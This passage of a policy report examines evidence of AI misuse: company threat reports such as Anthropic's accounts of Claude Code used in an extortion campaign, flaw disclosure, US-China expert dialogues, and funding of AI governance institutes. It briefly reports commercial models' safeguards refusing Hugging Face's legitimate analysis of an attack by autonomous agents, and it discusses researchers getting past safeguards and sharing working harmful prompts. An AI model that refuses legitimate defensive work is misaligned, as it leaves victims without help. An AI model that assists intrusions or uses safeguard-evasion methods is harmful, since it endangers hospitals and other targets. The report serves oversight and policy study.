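Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish threat reports. Google, unusually, both runs AI models and investigates break-ins at other organisations, so it has a better chance than most of connecting a request to its models with an intrusion. The Forum complains that each company's reports stand alone and weren't designed to be compared with the others.

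Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on safety research and common standards. The Forum also publishes briefs for outsiders, which Boulanin and colleagues found useful in their research. But they judged that the information companies release through the Forum, or in their own safety policies, remains very general. This information deals mostly with how companies manage risk, not with what attackers have done.

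Government institutes can get more access to AI models than most outsiders. The American institute has assessed dozens of models, some in classified settings, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). In June 2026 an executive order added classified tests by the National Security Agency, which will share findings only "as appropriate". These bodies may learn about actual misuse from intelligence agencies, but their tests mainly show what a model can do. In May, more than 100 researchers from 13 countries called for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, which suggests they thought existing arrangements were inadequate.

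Schemes for disclosing AI flaws follow the computer security practice of warning the maker before publishing, but such a flaw may be a way around a model's safeguards. Companies' terms of service deter independent testers, and Boulanin and colleagues add that the rules for these testers are unclear. Researchers also depend on access that developers can withdraw. Some jurisdictions have started to require developers to give access, but mainly to regulators and the evaluators they appoint.

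Even a generous disclosure scheme would not close the Forum's evidence gap, because a researcher who gets past a safeguard doesn't learn whether any criminal has done the same. The scheme might still prevent misuse, which is arguably better than recording it. The US government took a similar approach to ordinary software in July 2026, launching Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate fixing flaws in critical infrastructure.

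### What an outsider can check

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), one of the better-known company reports, covers an extortion campaign that used Claude Code, North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs, and a seller of AI-generated ransomware. The extortion campaign hit 17 organisations, including government bodies, health services and emergency services, according to Heise's *Threat report*.

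People with the right records can check some of this. A victim knows when the break-in happened, what the attacker took and how much money they demanded. An employer can find out whether a remote worker was an impostor. Police and other AI companies can look for the same people in their own files. Ordinary readers can check less because Anthropic described the extortion victims by sector and did not name them. It had good reason, since publicity could harm a hospital that had already been attacked.

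The conversations with Claude are the main evidence of what the model did, and only Anthropic and the attacker have them in full. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic's account of which tasks Claude carried out and which the attacker did alone. The claim that the attacker would otherwise have needed skilled help is even harder to check, because Anthropic could see what the attacker asked for but not what the attacker could have done without Claude or with another company's model.

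Readers also cannot tell how many similar campaigns Anthropic missed, or how it chose which cases to publish. A striking case makes the company look vigilant and its product look powerful, but the disclosure that criminals had used Claude against hospitals is also bad publicity. The cases are good evidence that such misuse happens, but they cannot show how common it is.

In 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified the attackers' behaviour using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that security firms also use, so other firms can compare their own cases with Anthropic's. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous attackers no longer stood out for their technical skill, but for how well they organised AI to carry out an operation.

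The sample may have influenced this conclusion. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) explains that the 832 accounts were only those Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly. Elaborate operations probably leave more detail than simple ones, so the study may make attackers look more sophisticated than they usually are. Some of the results also appeared in Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which brought them to more security professionals but didn't independently confirm them, because the data was still Anthropic's.

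Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic says it stopped the activity in each case and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. CyberScoop reported its conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. Anthropic can judge this only from the hackers it caught. The most skilled state hackers have good reason to avoid an American company's monitored service, and any who use open-weight models instead would not appear in its records.

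### Companies' reasons for secrecy

Company representatives told Boulanin and colleagues that full disclosure would help attackers. They considered the Frontier Model Forum the most useful place to share details with one another, and thought government AI institutes could offer formal channels for reporting.

Their argument was about how companies test models and how safeguards work. It is strong in those areas because an attacker who knows what triggers a ban can avoid it. It is much weaker for records of past misuse. A company could publish how many accounts it banned, for what kinds of harm, and how many cases a victim or the police confirmed, without revealing how it caught anyone. Officials could use these totals to begin comparing companies, and attackers would learn very little from them.

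Publishing records of misuse could also expose personal data, sensitive techniques and ongoing investigations, which Interpol wants to protect. Some of the people a company bans will turn out to be innocent, such as security researchers whose questions looked suspicious. These are good reasons to withhold names and conversations, and sometimes to delay a report, but not to withhold the totals indefinitely.

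Companies may also fear that the totals would hurt their reputation. A developer that searches hard for misuse will find more of it, so if it reports voluntarily, it may look more dangerous than a competitor that barely searches. If every large developer had to report the same categories, along with how it looked for misuse, readers could compare them more fairly. INTAiC can suggest the categories but cannot require anyone to use them.

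Sharing reports of misuse only with governments would sometimes be enough, since police can act on a private warning and publication might alert the suspect. But private reports are a poor basis for public decisions about AI. Officials who see only the cases a company sends them will find it hard to notice what is missing, and the public cannot judge whether the evidence justifies restricting a model.

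Outsiders may also notice problems that a company overlooks. At the UN meeting, the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, described an attack that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had reported a few days earlier. Hugging Face said autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked it, so it turned to an open-weight model, apparently from China. A developer that counted only the attackers it blocked would have recorded those refusals as a success. Hugging Face also published its account quickly, which shows that a victim can sometimes disclose an attack without waiting for the AI developer.

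The compromise in GovAI's reporting standard, in which an independent body checks what a company keeps secret, could also work for misuse. Such a body could draw a random sample of the accounts a company had banned, and another of accounts it had investigated but left alone. Random sampling would stop the company from presenting only its best cases. The body could check the company's judgements and publish how often it disagreed. Reviewers would see private conversations, so they would need a strict duty of confidentiality, and the company should remove names where it can.

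Such an audit would cost money and take investigators' time, but it would give officials a better idea of how far to trust company threat reports. It could not cover open-weight models that people run privately, because there are no central records to sample. Investigators would still have to infer misuse of those models from what victims report and what police find on suspects' computers.

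## Unofficial talks between the United States and China

AI companies are reluctant to share records of misuse, and rival governments are even more reluctant. The United States and China produce most of the leading AI models, and neither government readily tells the other what its country's models can do or who has misused them. Some discussion between the two countries therefore takes place in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. Official talks are called Track I. Experts in Track II dialogues may inform their governments but cannot make commitments on their behalf.

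### How a Track II dialogue works

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Most diplomatic forums discuss either civilian or military AI, but this dialogue covers both.

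The participants are scholars, technical experts and former officials. Colin Kahl, who has led the American side, ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. The Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts, not all of whom attend every round. The two teams usually meet in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation.

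Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue and now runs the Frontier Model Forum, explained the dialogue's rules at a public event transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). For the first few years the teams published nothing, which eased some of the pressure on the discussions. They also made time for dinners and private talks. Before the early rounds each side sent the other memos, and Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. A side that believes the other doesn't understand these failures and will rush unsafe weapons into service has a reason to rush as well, and the memos made that belief harder to hold.

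Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, designed war games for the dialogue. In her scenarios, an AI system causes an accident, and the players cannot tell whether the system is Chinese or American. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Schneider found that people could discuss even nuclear weapons through the games, and that the scenarios each team proposed showed what it feared most.

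The teams have also written a glossary. They compared the definitions that each government had already published for terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", rather than looking for definitions that both sides could accept. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on it, recalled that everyone agreed that the risks of AI needed to be managed but was not clear what the risks were. Some were older cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues had made much the same distinction between threats that AI expands and threats that it creates.

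Other dialogues try to reach joint conclusions. In October 2025 the China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, held the eighth round of their talks on the digital economy in Beijing. These talks are also off the record, but the participants agree on recommendations for their governments and publish them, in this case in the National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025). A busy official can use a list of recommendations more easily than a glossary, but the list can include only what both sides are willing to sign.

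Ideas from these talks reach officials informally. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a participant who used to work in the US government, says that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders for them. A government can then take up an idea or ignore it, with "total deniability". Chinese experts also publish their views at home. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that these views are not official policy but help shape the domestic debate. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, published an argument against the idea of an "AI race" days before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

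Deniability is probably the main reason governments tolerate the talks, which require little of them and keep some communication open when relations are bad. The talks still suffer when relations get worse. Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions between 2019 and 2024 progressed haltingly because of growing strategic differences, and Xiao told the Brookings audience that each new round of sanctions made the discussions harder.

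### Four essays on misuse by nonstate actors

Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* is a set of essays by four members of the dialogue: Kyle Chan and Michael O'Hanlon from the American delegation, and Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng from the Chinese one. They discuss whether the two countries could work together against criminals, terrorists and other nonstate actors who misuse AI.

Chan, who wrote the opening essay, is most worried about biological weapons and argues that AI tools can help people without expertise to develop them "at an expert level". This claim is stronger than the laboratory evidence supports, since Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant advantage. Better evidence supports Chan's concerns about cyberattacks and impersonation, where companies have already caught criminals using AI.

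Chan makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on the information a model gives about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons. This would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restricted model in either country. The countries could also exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, with examples of their prompts and the model's responses. Finally, they could set up hotlines. A terrorist group might attack one country and make the attack seem to come from the other, and a hotline would let the governments clear this up before either retaliated.

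O'Hanlon supports these ideas but doubts they will be enough. Nuclear programmes need large, distinctive buildings that inspectors can find, while a computer or a biological laboratory looks like any other. States have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon suggests screening people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools, but thinks such measures will probably work only if the major powers stop using advanced technology against each other. The essay therefore ends with what O'Hanlon calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a form of coexistence that both can accept.

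Qi focuses more on what would make cooperation feasible, and sets three conditions. The two countries should concentrate on specific dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or the design of pathogens, so that they need not agree about politics. They should start with small steps, such as adopting similar safeguards in parallel, and build on whatever works. The measures must also not hold back economic development, especially in poorer countries. Qi also argues that capability alone is a poor measure of danger, since an AI tool for designing biological molecules is most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised and materials cross borders easily. Biosecurity experts reasoned similarly when they told SIPRI and the UN that an attacker needs more than knowledge.

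Zheng thinks that cooperation between two countries is necessary but far from sufficient. Zheng's model is nuclear non-proliferation, which kept nuclear weapons from terrorists by controlling materials, making each state responsible for the firms and people within its borders, and establishing that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. Zheng accepts that nobody can control AI the way they control uranium, because AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use. Zheng therefore wants China and the United States to agree on a few red lines for the most catastrophic uses, then promote them through the United Nations.

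Zheng and Qi, the two Chinese authors, differ from each other about as much as from Chan. Zheng wants to restrict nonstate actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities and to the "enabling inputs" behind them. Qi warns against broad limits on the spread of AI and would rather strengthen regulators. Both reject any scheme to keep the technology from whole countries. They may have American chip export controls in mind, though neither mentions them.

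Chan's guidelines would work best for models that companies run on their own computers, and would do little to restrain open-weight ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models and chip controls among the issues the two governments still have to settle in their official dialogue.

Exchanging information about suspects would be harder than Chan suggests. The two governments do not agree on who is a malicious actor, and either could ask for information about dissidents in the name of security. Many hackers also have ties to a state, and Qi concedes that the state and nonstate worlds are not separate. Sharing information about methods, without names, would be a safer start. The hotline has a similar weakness, because a government that had launched an attack would also deny it. A denial would therefore need technical evidence, which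 intelligence agencies are often unwilling to show.

### Scientists and shared assessments

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists rather than security experts. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in England in October 2023. Participants at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. Two of these concern misuse. A system should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, and it should not be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.

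The scientists sign public statements, which give officials something to quote and get attention because the signatories are famous. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams said nothing in public for years. But the scientists are better placed to judge whether a company could test for a red line than whether a defence ministry would accept it. The former officials in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue are more useful for judging what a ministry would accept.

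Both kinds of talks can also draw on written assessments that neither government controls, such as *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February. Xiao cited its concerns about cyberattacks and biological misuse to support the case for cooperation. Because so many experts worked on the report, Chinese and American scholars can cite it without appearing to accept the other country's claims. The report reviews evidence but leaves governments to decide what to do.

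The second assessment, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), covers what researchers should study next. It sets out the results of a meeting that Singapore's government hosted in May 2026. Its contributors are the researchers who called for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, among others. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, GovAI, the Partnership on AI and Brookings also took part. One of the three lead writers came from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Several people took part in more than one of these efforts. Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Meserole all sat on the steering committee in Singapore. This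 overlap helps ideas spread, but it also makes agreement between the documents weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same view.

Much of the Singapore agenda concerns misuse. The contributors want more studies of how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. They are especially concerned about open-weight models, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Because nobody can recall such a model after its release, they regard its misuse as a shared international problem.

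Agreeing on research is easier than agreeing on rules. Casper and Mindermann stress that theirs is not a policy document, and the contributors took part as individuals, so Huawei and OpenAI have not promised anything. More research will also not give developers stronger incentives to use existing methods. The document acknowledges that developers need such incentives, and that these methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

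### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, and the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. The meeting went badly, and Ryan Hass of Brookings called it "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation. Washington sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led Beijing's delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, whereas Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

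In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before preparations for the new talks. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

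Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In Beijing in May, they agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington in September, they set up the dialogue and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

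Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident for the incident channel, or what either side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, calls it AI. The difference is harmless here because everyone knows what both texts are about. It would matter more if the two governments had to decide whether a particular failure belonged in the channel, and the experts' glossary is meant to expose that kind of confusion early.

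At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports that Trump opposed global rules and Xi asked for coordination on safety. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC about an agreement on military AI.

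According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent gave more than one version of this agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in another, AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first would cover a program that picks a single truck for a drone to follow, but the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even the stricter version might permit the targeting that AI Now criticises, in which a hurried analyst approves what the software recommends.

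### Did the unofficial talks make a difference?

The most likely success of these talks is the Lima statement. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on human control of nuclear decisions by April 2024, when Brookings published the point, and the two presidents endorsed it seven months later. Kahl told the Brookings audience that the participants were proud of this. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further, saying that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

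The order of events fits these claims but does not prove them. The United States committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear policy review, while Kahl was still at the Pentagon, so the American participants may have brought the idea to the dialogue from the government. If the dialogue contributed anything, it more likely showed that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle, which would have made it safer for American officials to propose. This is plausible, but the people who say so have mostly been the participants and their funder.

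Chan's proposed hotline resembles the incident channel of September 2026, but the resemblance is weaker evidence of influence. Hotlines have been a standard remedy since the Cold War, so officials could easily have thought of one without the essay. Bessent worked on the channel at meetings with Chinese officials just before the summit, and nothing in the public record connects the channel to the dialogue.

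The 2024 Geneva meeting is some evidence against the dialogue's influence. By then the experts had been talking for more than four years, partly, as Brookings put it, to help the governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. Yet the governments arrived expecting different agendas. Either the experts had not learned what each government wanted from official talks, or what they had learned did not reach the people who prepared the meeting.

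An official's account of where a phrase in an agreement came from would be better evidence of the talks' influence than any timeline. Such accounts are likely to be rare, because the deniability that makes the talks possible also hides any effect they have. The talks may have been worthwhile even if they influenced no agreement, because people who know each other can call one another in a crisis, and some of the American participants may return to government.

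### Leaks, cover and absent countries

Talks about dangerous technology might teach a rival something useful. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines this risk in *Topics for Track IIs*. One of its concerns is that participants might reveal how advanced their country's offensive or dual-use AI is, which their government may have good reasons to keep secret.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams avoid much of this danger because their glossary quotes definitions that were already public and their war games use invented events. The memos on how AI systems fail may discourage a rival from deploying an unreliable weapon, but they may also help the rival build a reliable one. Meserole thinks the exchange reduced the pressure to cut corners, which is probably worth the risk for weapons that could start a war by accident. Chan's plan to exchange examples of harmful prompts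 and answers is riskier, because anyone who receives a working method for getting past a safeguard can use it. The governments could begin by describing an attack and share the exact wording only when a developer needs it to fix the flaw.

Unofficial talks may also give a government cover, because its scholars can speak about restraint abroad while its army and companies carry on as before. In an essay of June 2026, Xiao praises Beijing's openness to dialogue and asks Washington to change its mindset, but asks for no similar change in Beijing. By January 2025, according to Schneider, the American government had published policies on the military use of AI, but the dialogue's members were still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. The American side has loyalties too. In 2024 Brookings advised Washington to broaden support among its allies for "its vision" of AI in national security.

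Edelman answers that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust, and that nobody wants to talk for the sake of talking. Both countries, for example, would suffer if a small group used AI to start an epidemic. This is a good reason to hold the talks, though it doesn't show that either government will act on them. Readers can at least check the published results. Unlike an essay calling for trust, a glossary that sets official definitions side by side makes it a little harder for a government to be vague about what it means by human control.

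Talks between the United States and China leave out most countries. Qi points out that many poorer states are heavily exposed to AI-assisted fraud and misinformation and lack the means to enforce rules against them. Chinese participants are quick to deny wanting a "G2" in which two powers govern AI for everyone else. In one of the CISS essays, Sun Chenghao proposes that the two countries ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle and then take it to the United Nations. After the Geneva meeting, Xu and Sun (2024) had already argued for wider participation in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*. Other countries could also act as go-betweens, and GovAI discussed this role for Britain at a roundtable.

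Meserole defends starting with just the United States and China. He argues that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons first emerged between the superpowers and then reached everyone else. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the superpowers held most of the weapons and could deny them to others, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model. It works better for Chan's safety guidelines. If the leading American and Chinese developers adopted them, attackers anywhere would find fewer powerful models without safeguards, and countries that had no part in the talks would also benefit.

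At a UN conference in Geneva in 2026, Edelman heard delegates suggest several ideas for a single body to oversee AI, including one like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Edelman doubted that an international organisation could keep pace with the technology, and warned that "intergovernmental" usually means that companies and civil society are left out. Leaving out companies would be a serious gap, since they hold most of the records of misuse. The Singapore meeting included companies, government institutes and civil society groups, but its contributors came from only 13 countries.

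## Funding, access and independence compared

Much of what independent institutes know about misuse comes from closed meetings, unnamed experts or company staff, so readers often cannot check it. Readers can at least ask who funds an institute and which companies or governments it relies on for information.

### Who pays

Partnership on AI took in $9.0 million in 2024 and spent $8.4 million, according to its US tax return (*Form 990*, 2026). According to its annual report for 2025, 53% of its revenue came from corporations and 47% from philanthropy, so it gets over half its money from the industry it advises.

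Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains how the organization tries to keep the companies that fund it from steering it. PAI treats their main contributions as general support, not as payment for particular projects. Its bylaws give companies and non-profits equal numbers of board seats. Directors approve the overall research plan but do not decide what a project concludes.

These rules protect PAI's conclusions better than its choice of subjects. If all the directors from companies opposed a plan, the non-profit directors, who make up half the board, could not outvote them. Companies can also stop giving money. PAI ran a deficit of about $2.5 million in 2021 and one of $1.5 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*. It could risk displeasing one member but not most of them, although its net assets of $7.2 million at the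 end of 2024 would probably cover the loss of all its corporate money for more than a year.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as the year before. In its annual report, it thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many smaller donors, but doesn't give amounts. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, lists ten grants to GovAI up to February 2025, worth about $13 million. Around $9.9 million was general support, and nearly all the rest was for training people and building the field. The two grants from February 2025 would have covered over a quarter of GovAI's spending that year.

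GovAI names no AI company among its donors, and none of its five board members lists a current job at a leading AI developer. But its annual report contains no conflict-of-interest rules, for example on whether a researcher who has advised a company on its safety policy may later assess that company or apply for a job there. This matters in practice because former fellows and scholars have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft.

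Foundations fund the AI Now Institute, which takes no money from corporate donors. It says that the grants generally support its broad goals and that no funder may influence its findings. It does not state its total income on its funding page. It gained tax-exempt status only in June 2025, and Holdings' *Ai Now Institute Inc*, a page in a database of non-profits, has no tax return for it.

Four grants to AI Now total about $3.9 million, which gives some idea of its size, though some of the money may have to last several years. The Ford Foundation approved two of them in November 2025, one for $1,015,000 (*General support and project support for institutional strengthening*) and one for $367,500. The MacArthur Foundation gave $2 million to expand AI Now's work on national security. Humanity AI, a pooled fund of ten foundations, gave $500,000, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces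 More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ford and MacArthur helped to found Humanity AI, so it is not a fully separate source of money.

The European Union paid for the SIPRI and UN training programme under a Council decision of November 2022. Boulanin and colleagues state that their conclusions are their own, not the EU's. The EU regulates AI models and pays for research, though it does not sell models, so the programme's advice to governments was partly advice to its funder.

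| Body | Size | Main source of money | Published safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI | $9.0 million income, $8.4 million spending (2024) | Companies 53%, philanthropy 47% | Main company gifts not tied to projects; half the board from non-profits; directors do not decide findings |
| GovAI | $11.9 million spending (2025) | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy | None in its annual report |
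| AI Now | No total on its funding page; recent grants of about $3.9 million | Foundations, including Ford and MacArthur | No corporate donors; funders may not influence findings |
| SIPRI and UN programme | No cost given in its final report | European Union | Authors alone responsible for the findings |

Most of these safeguards are meant to stop donors from interfering with research, but a donor seldom needs to interfere after choosing an institute that already shares its concerns. The Ford Foundation lists its smaller grant to AI Now as *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* of concentrated power in the tech industry. Ford's staff don't have to dictate findings, but they would be surprised if AI Now found that this power was harmless. Open Philanthropy likewise filed all ten of its GovAI grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

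### Access and the freedom to criticise

Advisory work gives GovAI information it could not get from published documents. Speakers at its November 2025 event in London included Britain's AI minister, the prime minister's AI adviser, and staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. An institute that talks to such people regularly can learn which safeguards a company is seriously considering and correct its mistakes before publishing. PAI's members get similar opportunities through its working groups.

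The drawback is that the institute then has something to lose. Even if no company threatens it, its researchers know that a harsh report might end the invitations. Outsiders cannot easily tell when this makes an author more cautious, because they don't see what the author removed. GovAI still criticises companies. In 2025 its researchers raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a riskier model. However, a company can accept criticism of its methods without losing a product or a customer. It is harder for an institute to press a company to stop selling something, which is the issue over which Access Now left PAI.

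AI Now is free to make such demands, and it has asked for commercial models to be kept out of military targeting. Its independence also leaves it with less inside knowledge, so it has to rely heavily on public documents, press reports and interviews. But an institute that keeps its distance from companies can still work with governments. The US Federal Trade Commission invited AI Now's leaders to advise it in 2021, and a staff member testified to New York's city council in October 2026. For an institute that wants new laws, officials are probably more useful contacts than a company's safety team.

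An institute that refuses corporate money still depends on companies, because developers control access to the strongest models. The Paris Peace Forum points out in its second white paper that testing also takes a lot of computing power. A model often does better when it is given longer to work, so an institute that can't afford this may conclude that the model is safer than it is. People would then be more likely to believe the mistaken conclusion because the institute is independent.

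A legal right to test models would reduce this problem, because developers could no longer punish critics by closing their accounts. Until researchers have that right, critics can use what better-connected institutes publish. For example, AI Now could check companies' model reports against GovAI's reporting standard without attending closed meetings.

### Whether philanthropy steers research

Boulanin and colleagues report that foundations gave $110–130 million in 2024 to work on speculative existential risks from advanced AI, a figure they took from a market information website. They also report that critics accuse these donors of drawing researchers away from more immediate harms. They cite a 2022 Wired article by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, for promoting a dangerous idea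 of AI safety.

The Paris Peace Forum gives better-sourced figures. It estimates that Open Philanthropy had made about $330 million in grants to the field by 2023, citing a chapter by Campos and Schiff in an academic handbook. It puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety and security research at roughly $200 million a year. Longview had directed more than $204 million to reducing AI risk by June 2026, including over $50 million in 2025. These figures also cover work on present-day systems, so they don't show how much went to the speculative risks that critics object to.

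The Forum largely agrees with the critics about influence. It concludes that AI safety research grew after 2016 mainly because of one foundation, which it does not name there but which is almost certainly Open Philanthropy. This allowed "a single set of strategic preferences" to shape fellowships, academic grants and new organisations at the same time. The Forum wrote the paper with the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

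When asked about its priorities, Open Philanthropy usually says it looks for problems that are important, possible to make progress on, and neglected by other donors. The Forum's history supports the claim of neglect, since only a few donors paid for AI safety research before Britain set up its institute in late 2023. On this view, the foundation built up a small field without taking money from another. Boulanin and colleagues also quote Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, as saying that people can and should deal with known and speculative risks at the same time.

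This reply is more convincing about money than about people. A foundation that would never have paid for research on biased algorithms took no money away from it. But good researchers are scarce, and well-paid fellowships affect what they choose to study. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them would otherwise have worked on immediate harms, so while the donors' influence on the field is fairly well established, the damage from it is not.

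Misuse also fits badly into this dispute because it ranges from engineered epidemics to ordinary fraud. GovAI, which depends on the donors Gebru had in mind, has studied both. Its study of the power grid reached a reassuring conclusion, which is some evidence that it is independent of donors who worry about catastrophes. A finding by AI Now that a military AI system worked well would be similar evidence.

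Agreement between institutes is also weaker evidence when the same few donors fund them, even if those donors never interfere. The Future of Life Institute, for example, helped pay for the 2018 report on malicious use, the Federation of American Scientists' roundtables and the Institute for Security and Technology's survey.

Other foundations are now spending more. Those behind Humanity AI plan to give over $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. That is about half of what the Forum estimates donors give to AI safety each year. In Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, argues that the stakes are too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies". The fund's first grantees include AI Now, PAI and the research institute Gebru founded. Competition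 between donors with different views probably protects against steering better than any one donor's promise not to interfere.

### Research on misuse that falls between donors

The Forum's second white paper examines who funds public-interest research on how attackers might use AI. The Forum and its French partner consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. They estimate that donors give about $1 to safety and security research for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, and that almost none of the donated money reaches work on AI and cyberattacks. Their own figures imply a wider gap, because they put investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which would be at least 500 times the $200 million from donors.

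The Forum argues that how donors divide the money matters more than the total. AI safety has its own donors, while governments and companies pay for most cybersecurity research. The Hewlett Foundation was one of the few large philanthropic donors in cybersecurity, giving $160 million between 2014 and 2023, when its programme ended as planned. A project that combines the two fields may go to reviewers who understand only one. Respondents described work that was too applied for a research grant but not developed enough for an implementation grant.

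Governments have not filled the gap. Several have set up institutes that test models, but the ones in Germany and Japan do not fund outside researchers. Italy set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, but the money goes to companies as venture capital. Britain is the main exception, with several grant schemes for AI safety, some open to researchers abroad.

Grants are also slow. An American donor told the Forum that at least five months pass between a call for proposals and the first payment. Within three months, by comparison, researchers revised their estimate of how fast AI's hacking abilities were growing. Relying on a few donors adds another risk. The research fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund disappeared and its grantees suddenly lost their support.

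The Forum suggests reserving some money for risky proposals, or drawing lots between good proposals that reviewers cannot rank. These ideas are reasonable, though the Forum is inviting donors to join its network and so has an interest in finding a gap. Hewlett has already started to respond with a new $100 million, five-year programme, announced in July 2026, whose priorities include protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats.

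### Who is missing

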